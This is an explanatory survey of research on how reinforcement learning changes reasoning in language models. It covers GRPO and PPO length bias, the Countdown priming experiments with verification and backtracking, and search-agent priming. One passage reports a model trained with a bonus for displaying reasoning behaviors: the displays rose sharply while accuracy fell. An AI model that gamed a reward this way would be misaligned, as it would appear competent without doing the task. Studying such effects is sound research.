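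Training can also improve the timing of reflection. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterward, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model gave more false alarms but became much better at distinguishing solutions with an error from those without. This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can do more than make reflection more frequent, though it comes from one training run and one kind of error.

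### Dividing by length

Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Countdown to examine whether more reflection made responses longer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else. Responses first got shorter, because the easiest gains came from finishing within the limit and formatting the answer. After step 88, they got longer as the model tried more combinations. They conclude that length grew because of the reward, not because self-reflection emerged. But on this task, retrying is a form of reflection, so the two explanations overlap.

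Their March paper has a stronger argument, about the GRPO formula. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but its usual form then divides each token's contribution by the length of the response. The table shows the resulting weight on each token for two correct and two wrong responses, multiplied by 10,000 for readability.

| Response | Advantage in GRPO | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
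|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +1 | +5.0 | +0.5 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | +1 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Suppose the two wrong responses begin identically and diverge at a single token. GRPO lowers the probability of the token that led to the shorter response two and a half times as strongly as that of the token that led to the longer one, so the model is more likely to produce the longer response next time. Between the two correct responses, the bias favors the shorter one, so GRPO encourages short correct answers and long wrong ones.

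The last column shows the correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). It divides by a constant, here 10,000, so response length no longer affects the weight. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. At first, responses grew in both runs as the reward rose. After the reward leveled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. The two versions had similar accuracy on the test sets, but wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. The bias therefore does not explain all of the early growth, but it probably caused much of the later growth.

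This could also affect replications that used PPO. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations and all of them did.

### Wrong answers and the end of a response

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that this analysis accounts only for the denominator. A longer response also has more tokens to add up, so the two wrong responses in the table receive the same total push (4,000 × 2.5 = 10,000 × 1.0). The totals are equal, but the extra tokens come after the point where the responses diverge and don't restore the missing weight at that point. Their alternative argument for correct responses also compares the first tokens of a short and a long response and also depends on the ratio of their lengths.

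Their main account concerns PPO, which gives each token its own advantage. A setting called λ controls how far the final reward reaches back. At the common value of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end feels only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of its effect. Added up over a long response, these weights come to about 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, however long it is. Averaging over the T tokens of the response then gives, approximately,

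loss = −R × 20 / T

where R is the final reward minus what PPO's second network predicted just before the end. With R = −0.5, a wrong response has a loss of 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues infer that PPO lengthens wrong responses because this lowers the loss.

This argument also depends on dividing the loss by response length, since otherwise the loss would be the same at any length. A lower loss for long responses doesn't by itself push the model to write them, because each update only changes the probabilities of tokens in responses the model has already written. A better explanation is that with λ below 1, the penalty for a wrong answer falls mostly on the last few tokens, including the one that ends the response. Training makes this ending token less likely, so the model keeps writing. Fatemi and colleagues make a similar point about the ending token in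 GRPO.

Their experiments support the broader claim that the algorithm can change length without improving reasoning. They trained a small distilled R1 model with PPO on four problems that it never solved, so every response earned a reward of −0.5, and responses grew longer. When they trained it with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, every advantage was zero. Only the term that keeps the model close to its reference copy still affected training, and responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

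They suggest finishing training with a short round of PPO on problems the model sometimes solves. Training on only eight such problems cut the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model's average response on MATH500 from 3,718 tokens to 2,041, while accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.3%. On AIME 2024, the model used 37% fewer tokens and accuracy fell from 53.3% to 51.7%. They describe accuracy as preserved, which slightly overstates the result.

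### Does this explain R1-Zero?

The length bias applies to the form of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* introduced and many open-source projects copied. The formula Guo and colleagues published in *Nature* doesn't divide by length. It uses the ratio of the whole response's probability under the new and old versions of the model, and the gradient of that ratio gives each token the full advantage regardless of the response's length. If DeepSeek's code followed this formula, R1-Zero's training didn't have the length bias, although it still divided by the standard deviation. But the code may have differed from the published formula, as it does in open-source versions of PPO.

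The responses themselves offer better evidence. Liu and colleagues report average lengths in characters for DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on the same 500 questions.

| Response | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Dividing by response length should make wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter, but both became about eight times as long. R1-Zero also solved harder questions, which need longer answers, but even its correct responses were nearly five times as long as the base model's incorrect ones. The length bias is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that R1-Zero's responses grew. Raising the length cap late in training and longer reasoning, including reflection, probably both contributed.

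### What later runs found, and what trainers changed

Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen responses. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses to each MATH500 question from two small Qwen models and found that average length was about the same before and after training. In *Beyond Markovian* (2025), responses from three models mostly got shorter as training went on. The paper attributes this to the models losing reflective habits that had helped little.

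Other work supports the idea that wrong answers drive some of the growth in length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler method, repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own responses, produced longer outputs with both correct and incorrect responses than with only correct ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions lengthen responses under GRPO because the model gets more answers wrong. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the length bias fairly minor in GRPO, where correct and incorrect responses roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm in which correct responses dominate the updates and responses tend to get shorter.

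In their survey of post-training, Wang and colleagues list several methods besides Dr. GRPO that don't divide by response length. *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that this gives every token in the group the same weight.

Developers also began to raise the cap on response length in stages. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepScaleR's cap rose from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and Skywork-OR1's reached 32,000. Average length in these runs partly follows the developers' schedule, so longer responses alone are poor evidence that the model reasons differently.

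*Ring-Zero* used the division by length to control response length, leaving it out in the first stage to encourage longer responses and restoring it later to stop them from growing. Liu and colleagues found that the same division made responses longer. Both results can hold because the division shortens correct answers and lengthens wrong ones, so its overall effect depends on how often the model is right. By the later stage, Ring-Zero's model was solving most AIME problems, so the pressure toward short correct answers could plausibly dominate.

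## March 2025: four behaviors that help a model learn, and how to instill them first

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies habits that a base model already has, two models with different habits should respond differently to the same training. In March 2025, Gandhi and colleagues at Stanford University and the company SynthLabs reported that, given the same training, a small Qwen model learned a number puzzle about twice as well as a Llama model of the same size. They traced the gap to four behaviors in the models' text, then closed it by training Llama on examples of those behaviors before reinforcement learning began.

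### Two models and one puzzle

The puzzle was Countdown, which *Stream of Search* had used a year earlier. In Gandhi and colleagues' example, the player has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They chose Countdown because it requires planning and search but little mathematical knowledge, so differences in what the models know should matter less.

Each puzzle has fairly few possible sequences of moves. At each step, the player picks two numbers and can combine them in at most six ways (a + b, a × b, a − b, b − a, a ÷ b and b ÷ a). With four numbers, there are 6 pairs to choose from at the first step, 3 at the second and 1 at the third, which makes at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences. With three numbers, there are at most 18 × 6 = 108. Half of the puzzles had three numbers and half had four. Responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long, enough for about 50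 attempts at 20 tokens each. A model that keeps trying new combinations will therefore solve many of these puzzles, especially those with three numbers.

Gandhi and colleagues trained the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with PPO for 250 steps, using the same settings for both. At each step, the model made four attempts at each of 256 puzzles. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, with a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. The researchers preferred PPO to GRPO because it was more stable, though the two performed about equally well.

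Both models solved few puzzles at first. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to rise, reaching about 60% by the end. Llama finished at about 30%. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, later trained the same Qwen model in nearly the same way and got about 58%, so the Qwen result seems reliable.

### The four behaviors

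To explain the gap, Gandhi and colleagues looked for reasoning that doesn't go straight from question to answer. They chose four behaviors that are easy to recognize and that people also use on hard problems. The table gives the paper's sample phrase for each behavior and an example using the puzzle above.

| Behavior | What the model does | Sample phrase | On the example puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
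| Verification | Checks a result | "Let's verify this result by..." | 30 + 25 − 3 × 4 is 43, not 32. |
| Backtracking | Explicitly drops a failing approach | "This approach won't work because..." | Adding 25 and 30 gives too much, so subtract them instead. |
| Subgoal setting | Splits the problem into steps | "To solve this, we first need to..." | First make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. |
| Backward chaining | Works back from the desired result | "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." | 32 is 8 × 4, so look for an 8. |

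In Countdown, verification only requires the model to compare a number with the target, which is much easier than finding a mistake in a proof. One of the examples in the counting instructions is "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22". Subgoal setting and backward chaining overlap, since making an 8 is a subgoal that the model finds by working backward from 32.

Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count how many distinct times each behavior occurred in each response. They prompted it with four questions, one per behavior, with examples of what to look for, and then averaged the counts over responses.

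Kim and colleagues reused these instructions with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared its counts with a human rater's on 80 responses. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for verification and 0.92 for backtracking, but only 0.56 for subgoal setting and 0.58 for backward chaining. Counts of the first two behaviors are therefore fairly trustworthy, at least when a strong model does the counting, but small changes in counts of the other two mean little.

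The counts also depend on response length. Gandhi and colleagues counted every occurrence of a behavior, so a response that tries twelve combinations and rejects each one scores 12 for verification. Some of the rise in Qwen's counts would therefore have come from its longer responses alone. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which extends the catalog with behaviors such as summarizing progress, counts each behavior at most once per response. The response with twelve combinations would then score 1, and the total would measure how many responses contain any checking rather than how much the model checks.

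Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama did. Llama-3.1-70B, with more than 20 times as many weights as the small Llama model, showed more of them than that model but still rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen's verification and backtracking rose along with its accuracy, while Llama rarely showed any of the four throughout.

This is only a correlation, and the two models differ in many other ways. For example, Qwen might have learned the game faster because it saw more arithmetic during pretraining. To isolate the effect of the behaviors, Gandhi and colleagues added them to Llama.

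### Priming Llama

A little training beforehand could matter so much because a helpful behavior can fail to spread if the model rarely uses it. With 1,024 responses per step, a 250-step run produces 256,000 responses. Suppose, using invented rates, that a model backtracks in one response out of 1,000 and that a tenth of those responses are correct. The whole run would produce only about 26 successful examples of backtracking. If the model instead backtracked in half of its responses, with the same success rate, the run would produce 12,800.

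Gandhi and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the examples, telling it which behaviors to use and forbidding the others. Of the five sets, one contained only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behavior, and one contained all four behaviors. Claude worked through 1,200 puzzles for each set. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of the responses in five passes and held back 200 for evaluation. They then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

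They also made two control sets, one with empty reasoning traces and one with meaningless filler matched in length to the traces in the set with all four behaviors. Another set contained all four behaviors but only wrong solutions.

| Llama's priming data | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty traces | About 30–35% |
| Filler of matched length | About 30–35% |
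| Claude's traces with backtracking, alone or combined | Large gains; at or above unprimed Qwen's level with the best sets |
| Claude's traces with all four behaviors, wrong solutions only | Same as with correct solutions |

The filler control rules out the possibility that Llama only needed to be trained to write long responses. Both controls also show that fine-tuning on text in the right format isn't enough by itself.

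After priming with empty control traces, Qwen stopped exploring the four behaviors and learned less well. Adding the behaviors helped Llama and removing them hurt Qwen, which is much better evidence that they help a model learn than the original comparison between the two models.

Every behavior set included backtracking, however, so the experiment can't show what verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining would have done alone. Backtracking is the only behavior that all the successful sets share, and it is also the most likely to help, because the game rewards repeated attempts.

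### Wrong solutions with the right behaviors

The result for wrong solutions is the paper's most surprising, because developers usually discard incorrect examples before fine-tuning. DeepSeek, for instance, kept only correct traces when it made the training data for R1. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviors matter more than whether the solutions are correct.

This is easier to understand in Countdown, where even a successful search consists mostly of failed attempts. A model learns nearly the same habits from a trace with nine failed attempts and a success as from one with ten failed attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewards only correct answers, so it can teach the model what the priming examples left out. In a subject where a wrong solution contains false facts or invalid steps, errors in the examples might do more harm.

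Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, found something similar without using a stronger model's traces. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on eight kinds of puzzle and separated its correct responses from its wrong ones. They then used each group to prime a fresh copy of the model before another round of reinforcement learning. On all but one kind of puzzle, priming with wrong responses raised or lowered the final accuracy in the same cases as priming with correct ones. (Sudoku had no correct responses to compare.)

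Cai and colleagues then shuffled their best priming examples, so that each question came with the reasoning and answer for a different question. The examples still contained well-formed backtracking, but reinforcement learning made hardly any progress. On Countdown, the reward stopped rising after 60 to 80 updates. Priming therefore does more than teach a style of writing, since the reasoning in the examples has to be about the question, even if it ends in a wrong answer.

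### What training kept

Gandhi and colleagues also counted the behaviors in primed Llama's responses during reinforcement learning. When they had primed it with all four, backtracking and verification became more frequent, while subgoal setting and backward chaining became less frequent. They say that training amplified the useful behaviors and suppressed the rest.

Kim and colleagues saw much the same pattern in an unprimed Qwen model. Verification rose the most, followed by backtracking. Subgoal setting and backward chaining rose a little, then gradually declined. Language models count these last two behaviors least reliably, so their decline is less certain than the rise in verification and backtracking.

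Even if the decline is real, it doesn't prove that these two behaviors were useless. Each persisted through training when Gandhi and colleagues paired it with backtracking alone. It may have survived because it did no harm, or because it helped when the model had no verification to rely on. With all four behaviors available and only 1,024 tokens, trying many combinations and comparing each with the target may have been more efficient than planning.

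Qwen also stopped commenting on its failed attempts as training went on, a change that is harder to measure with counts. *SkillFactory* (2025), which presents a later method for teaching such behaviors, includes another Countdown trace with this kind of implicit reflection and retrying.

The model must still have compared its results with the target somehow, because otherwise it would have had no reason to stop at the right one. A falling count of verification could therefore mean that the model checks its results without writing the checks out. It could also mean that the model needs fewer attempts, which is how Kim and colleagues explain the decline of a different behavior, switching to a new approach, after about step 160.

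In a game like Countdown, researchers could measure checking without relying on the model's comments. A program can evaluate every combination in a response and record whether the model stops as soon as it reaches the target, and how often it stops at a wrong result and gives that as its answer. A model that checks without saying so would do well on both measures. Backtracking is easier to detect than verification because each new attempt has to appear in the text, but a classifier looking for *explicit* revision could still miss a retry that the model doesn't announce.

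This matters for training as well as measurement. If developers rewarded a model for each verification phrase, they would encourage it to write a longer, commented version of a search that it could do just as well without comments.

### Teaching the behaviors with ordinary mathematics

Claude's examples were all Countdown puzzles, so priming might have taught Llama tricks specific to the game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried to teach the behaviors with general mathematical text.

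They first measured how common the behaviors are in such text. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to classify 200,000 randomly chosen documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical text for pretraining. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even in these documents.

The researchers then sorted OpenWebMath documents into those that showed the behaviors and those that showed hardly any. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a first-person train of thought and an answer. This produced two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. They continued pretraining Llama on one set or the other, then ran reinforcement learning on Countdown.

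After training on the set rich in the behaviors, Llama performed about as well as Qwen, and the behaviors stayed frequent throughout reinforcement learning. After training on the other set, Llama improved only a little and behaved much like the original model. The behaviors carried over from general mathematics to the number puzzle Countdown, so priming is unlikely to have worked only by teaching Llama to play that game.

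The two sets differ in their rewriting instructions as well as their original documents. The body of the paper describes the rewriting as preserving the natural presence or absence of the behaviors. But according to the appendix, the researchers explicitly told the rewriting model to include the behaviors in the first set and left that instruction out for the second. Qwen-2.5-32B may therefore have added some of the backtracking that Llama learned from.

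This doesn't undermine the conclusion that text rich in the behaviors helps. Both sets had the same format, size and rewriting model, so Llama didn't improve just from training on text written by a larger Qwen model. But the experiment doesn't show that developers could get the same benefit just by selecting the right web pages. The documents in the two sets may also have differed in subject or type. For instance, pages with the behaviors are more likely to contain worked problems, while the others might mostly state definitions and results.

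### How strong is the causal claim?

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviors are a causal factor in whether a model improves through reinforcement learning. Their controls support this well, but they don't rule out the important possibility that Llama could also have benefited from the arithmetic in Claude's traces. Those traces contain many worked combinations of numbers, chosen by a much stronger model, and the filler contains no arithmetic. A better control would be traces with real arithmetic but no backtracking.

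Cai and colleagues made such traces with a search program. For each Countdown puzzle, the program recorded the direct route to a solution, then added a chosen number of wrong branches, each followed by a return to the last good position. They fine-tuned models on one version of the data and then trained them with reinforcement learning. The table shows their final accuracy in percent.

| Backtracks in each priming trace | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-2B |
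|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.6 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| 2 | 48.2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 44.4 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 29.3 |

One backtrack per trace gave the best result for all four models and raised Llama's accuracy by 25 points over direct solutions. Because no stronger language model wrote these traces and all of them ended in correct answers, the result fills the gap in the original experiment and identifies backtracking as a cause. Length can't explain the result, because traces with three backtracks were longer and gave much worse results. More of a helpful behavior isn't always better, since maximizing backtracking would have made three of these models worse than if they had never seen it.

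Kim and colleagues also compared two kinds of real reasoning. They primed models with 500 Countdown solutions written either as a conversation between several characters or as one person's reasoning. Both sets covered the same puzzles and ended in correct answers. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B reached 40% with the conversations and about 18% with the monologues. They attribute the difference to the conversational structure. But in the samples they print, the conversation includes a false start and "Wait, let me recalculate", while the monologue goes straight to the solution and then verifies it. If the other examples are similar, the experiment may be another test of backtracking.

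It is also unclear whether priming raises a model's final accuracy or only speeds up its learning. Kim and colleagues state in their main text that the conversation-primed models reach higher final accuracy, but they write in a figure caption that both versions eventually converge. In a run of 250 steps, a model that is still improving slowly can look as if it has stopped.

### Are the behaviors necessary?

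Gandhi and colleagues sometimes make the stronger claim that certain behaviors are necessary for self-improvement, but they have weaker evidence for it. Unprimed Llama rose to about 30% while showing hardly any of the behaviors, so a model can improve somewhat without them. Kou and colleagues' Qwen models also made large gains in mathematics while almost never writing "wait", though a model can check or backtrack without that word.

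The comparison between Qwen and Llama also depends on the setup. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained the instruction-following versions of both models on Countdown without priming, and tuned the PPO and GRPO settings separately for each model.

| Accuracy on Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.2% | 10.0% |
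| PPO | 35.3% | 20.1% |
| GRPO, 8 responses per question | 39.4% | 30.9% |
| GRPO, 30 responses per question | 38.8% | 32.5% |
| Evolution strategies | 51.6% | 60.5% |

Llama did better than Qwen with both PPO and GRPO, the reverse of the original result. Instruction training may have changed the models' habits, so this doesn't directly contradict Gandhi and colleagues. But Qiu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made little progress unless they precisely tuned the learning rate and the penalty for drifting from the original model, so giving two models identical settings may favor one of them. This is less of a problem for the priming experiments, because they compare versions of the same model.

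The last row of the table shows the result of training with evolution strategies instead of reinforcement learning. This method adds random noise to the model's weights to make a set of variants (30 in this study), tests each one, and moves the weights toward the variants that received the most reward. Because it explores by changing weights rather than by sampling different responses, it may depend less on the habits a model starts with. Unprimed Llama reached 51.6% this way, which suggests that its limit under reinforcement learning was partly due to the algorithm.

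In a later study, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), the same Llama model reached only 37.4% after 100 rounds of evolution strategies, compared with 37.8% for GRPO, so the advantage evidently depends on the details of the training. In both studies, though, unprimed Llama finished between 35% and 40% with ordinary reinforcement learning, not far above its result in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Its plateau without priming therefore seems real, even if Qwen's lead is less so.

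Backtracking also seems to help a model's later learning more than its immediate performance. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that models that had learned to backtrack on Countdown did worse than models that had learned direct solutions when both had the same computing budget. The backtracking models closely copied the search paths in their training data, while the direct models found more efficient strategies. But after further training with GRPO, the backtracking model discovered new ways to search and improved substantially. A developer who compared the two models right after fine-tuning could therefore have chosen the one with less room to improve.

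All of these results come from small models, with at most 8 billion weights, and mostly from a game that suits backtracking unusually well. An attempt takes a few tokens, a failure is obvious at once, and there are at most a few thousand combinations of four numbers to try. Cai and colleagues repeated their experiment on two other puzzles and got different results. On ARC-1D, where the model has to infer a rule that changes one row of symbols into another, direct solutions worked best for every model, and one backtrack per trace lowered Llama's accuracy from 91.5% to 85.3%. On Sudoku, where a wrong entry may not cause a contradiction until many moves later, Llama's accuracy rose from 9.6% with no backtracks to 26.9% with ten.

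## After March 2025: teaching the behaviors beyond one number game

Gandhi and colleagues had tested priming only on Countdown and mainly with 3-billion-parameter models. Other researchers tried similar ideas on mathematics, mazes and web search, some with thousands of times as much training text. Teaching a model the behaviors before reinforcement learning usually helped. But in most of these studies the model also learned something else, such as mathematics or a stronger model's way of working, so the behaviors account for only part of the gain.

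Few studies come close to a clean test of priming, which would train two copies of a model on examples that differ only in whether they contain the behavior, then put both through the same reinforcement learning.

### Checking and correcting in mathematics

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught models to alternate between solving a problem and verifying the answer. The model tries again if it judges its answer wrong and stops if it judges it correct. To make the training examples, they sampled the model's own answers to MATH problems, placed up to three wrong attempts before a correct one, and added a verification after each attempt. Harder problems got more attempts. Training skipped the tokens of the wrong attempts so that the model would learn to judge such attempts but not to produce them.

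They also wanted verifications that do more than solve the problem again. In one problem, 27 increased by twice a number is 39, and the model answers 6. A good check puts 6 back into the problem and confirms that 27 + 2 × 6 = 39.

The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500 and average percent accuracy over seven mathematics tests. The "QwQ traces" row is a control in which the model imitates a similar number of traces from QwQ-32B-Preview.

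| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH500 | Average | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 51.0 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 36.6 |
| Fine-tuned on QwQ traces | 80.2 | 58.4 | 51.4 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuned on S2R examples | 81.6 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 36.7 |
| S2R examples, then reinforcement learning | 84.4 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 40.3 |

Qwen's jump from 51.0% to 81.6% took only 3,111 examples, but it came before any reinforcement learning, and QwQ's traces did nearly as well.

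Self-correction probably explains little of the improvement. Ma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the share of wrong first answers that Qwen corrected from 6.5% to 13.6%, and halved the share of correct ones it changed to wrong ones, from 2.0% to 1.0%. But if these rates hold on MATH500, a final score of 84.4% means that about 82.9% of first answers were already correct. Correcting wrong answers would then add 2.3 points and changing correct ones would subtract 0.8, for a net gain of 1.5 points, so nearly all of the improvement would have come from better first answers.

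The S2R examples barely changed Llama's average until reinforcement learning began. The main results don't include a Llama model trained with reinforcement learning but without the examples, or one trained on QwQ's traces before reinforcement learning. The study is therefore compatible with the priming hypothesis but doesn't test it.

The training also helped on other subjects. Qwen's accuracy on FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, rose from 37.9% to 61.6%. But the final model recognized only 29% of its own wrong answers on that test, slightly fewer than before reinforcement learning, so better checking probably doesn't explain the gain there either.

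### Priming a search agent

A search agent answers a question by running a series of web searches and reading the results. In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) looked for behaviors that help with this. They took 500 questions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not, and had Gemini models compare the traces. The comparison yielded four behaviors: verifying information across sources, judging which sources are authoritative, changing the search in response to results, and recovering from mistakes. This method would pick up any habit that distinguishes a strong model from a weak one, whether or not the habit helps.

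Their priming experiment is much better controlled. All the examples came from one collection of Gemini traces, and only the selection rule differed. Each set contained about 20,000 search steps, and every model then went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent on three web search tests.

| Priming examples | Steps per trace | Qwen3-1.7B before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B after | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct after |
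|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.7 | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| Random traces | 4.6 | 12.5 | 18.4 | 17.2 |
| Correct traces | 3.9 | 12.6 | 20.0 | 17.4 |
| Traces with all four behaviors | 6.8 | 11.8 | 22.3 | 19.9 |
| All four behaviors, correct only | 5.9 | 11.3 | 23.6 | – |
| All four behaviors, wrong only | 7.6 | 9.3 | 23.5 | – |

(The paper prints 13.3 for Llama with correct traces, but the three scores behind it average 17.4.)

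Selecting traces for their behaviors worked better than selecting them for correct answers, although half of the behavior-rich traces were wrong. This comparison held the teacher constant and is the best evidence for priming outside of puzzles. Wrong traces also primed Qwen as well as correct ones did, as in Countdown. The abstract's 37% gain is for primed Llama over unprimed Llama. The gain over Llama primed on correct traces was about 14%.

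Some of the remaining gain may be noise. The set with all four behaviors is roughly half correct and half wrong, so its result should fall between those of the correct-only and wrong-only sets, but it was more than a point below both. Qwen's 2.3-point lead is therefore not very secure, though Llama's similar lead makes chance a less likely explanation.

Length is a bigger concern, because the behavior-rich traces averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 3.9 for the correct ones, and a model that imitates longer searches will run more searches. Jin and colleagues present the extra steps as a benefit of priming, and they may be right. To show that the behaviors matter apart from length, they would need a comparison with equally long traces in which the behaviors are rare.

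They also primed Qwen with traces selected only for verification. Qwen then scored 17.4%, compared with 19.7% after priming with an equally large set containing all four behaviors. But 72% of the random traces already contained verification, so selecting for it changed the data fairly little, and the result doesn't show that a single behavior is too few.

An attempt to reward the behaviors directly backfired. In this run, the reward was

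reward = correct + 0.1 × number of different behaviors in the trace

The share of Qwen's traces with error recovery rose from 39.7% to 86.5%, but accuracy on GAIA, one of the three tests, was 7.8%, compared with 16.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. (The paper's main results give 11.7% for the latter, which would still be better.) When every rollout for a question is wrong, the bonus is the only signal, as with Kimi's length penalty, so training favors the trace that displays the most behaviors. This probably happened often because the model was so weak.

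Under the ordinary reward, error recovery fell from 39.7% to 11.2% while accuracy rose. A model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to recover from, so a drop in error recovery can be a good sign.

### What the examples need to contain

A month before the Countdown study, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged example traces in different ways to see what a model learns from them (*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with damaged versions. They used no reinforcement learning, so the results concern imitation rather than priming itself. The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics tests.

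| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All reasoning keywords, such as "wait", removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

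(The paper prints 56.7% for the original model, but the four scores behind it average 54.2%.)

Removing the keywords lowered accuracy by only about three points. After training on traces with two-thirds of their steps deleted, the model used such keywords 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as many tokens, but its accuracy was 53.5%, slightly below the original model's. After training on traces with shuffled steps, it opened over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. These results are strong evidence that the keywords by themselves do little to improve accuracy.

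Li and colleagues' conclusion that structure matters and content doesn't is too simple, because shuffling steps damages the content as well. A step that relies on a result the trace hasn't derived yet is bad mathematics, even if every sentence in it is true. Deleting steps removes ordinary calculation along with any backtracking. A safer conclusion is that a trace can contain many errors and still be useful, as long as it is coherent reasoning about the question. Cai and colleagues reached a similar result when they paired puzzles with reasoning about other puzzles.

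A dedicated token makes backtracking easier to isolate. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues built examples that follow a correct solution partway, take one wrong step, and then include a special token meaning "go back". As in S2R, training skipped the wrong step. At inference time, software samples several continuations. If one contains the token, the software either discards it or returns to the point before the mistake. It then keeps the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability.

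On Countdown, the examples alone barely helped a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On targets that appeared in training, it solved 28.9% of puzzles when it wrote a single response to each, always choosing the most probable token, compared with 28.6% for a copy trained only on correct solutions. With 32 sampled continuations and no backtracking, it solved 70.7%, and allowing it to backtrack once added about three points, bringing the figure to 73.5%. So the backtracking token helped mostly by letting the software reject bad attempts.

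Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions this search had found. After three rounds, it solved 79.6% of puzzles in a single response of about 34 tokens, which left little room for visible search. Backtracking had helped produce the training data, but the final model no longer had to write the backtracking out.

The result was different for mazes. In 20-by-20 grids, the model found the correct path in a single response 89.3% of the time after training with the backtracking examples, compared with 62.2% after training on correct paths alone. Whether learning to recognize a wrong step improves the model's first attempt appears to depend on the task.

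### Hundreds of billions of tokens

Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used it to find out why small Llama models respond poorly to reinforcement learning. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning on MATH problems without mid-training it first, the model began its responses with an answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

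Researchers mid-trained copies of one model on different texts, using 20 billion tokens for each copy, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The quality of the mathematical web pages mattered most. Mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains, while with FineMath-4plus the gains were small and the model still repeated itself. Adding short worked solutions to MegaMath-Web-Pro didn't improve results further. Adding long traces from R1, which include reflection and backtracking, did improve them, though these models were also allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, twice the usual limit.

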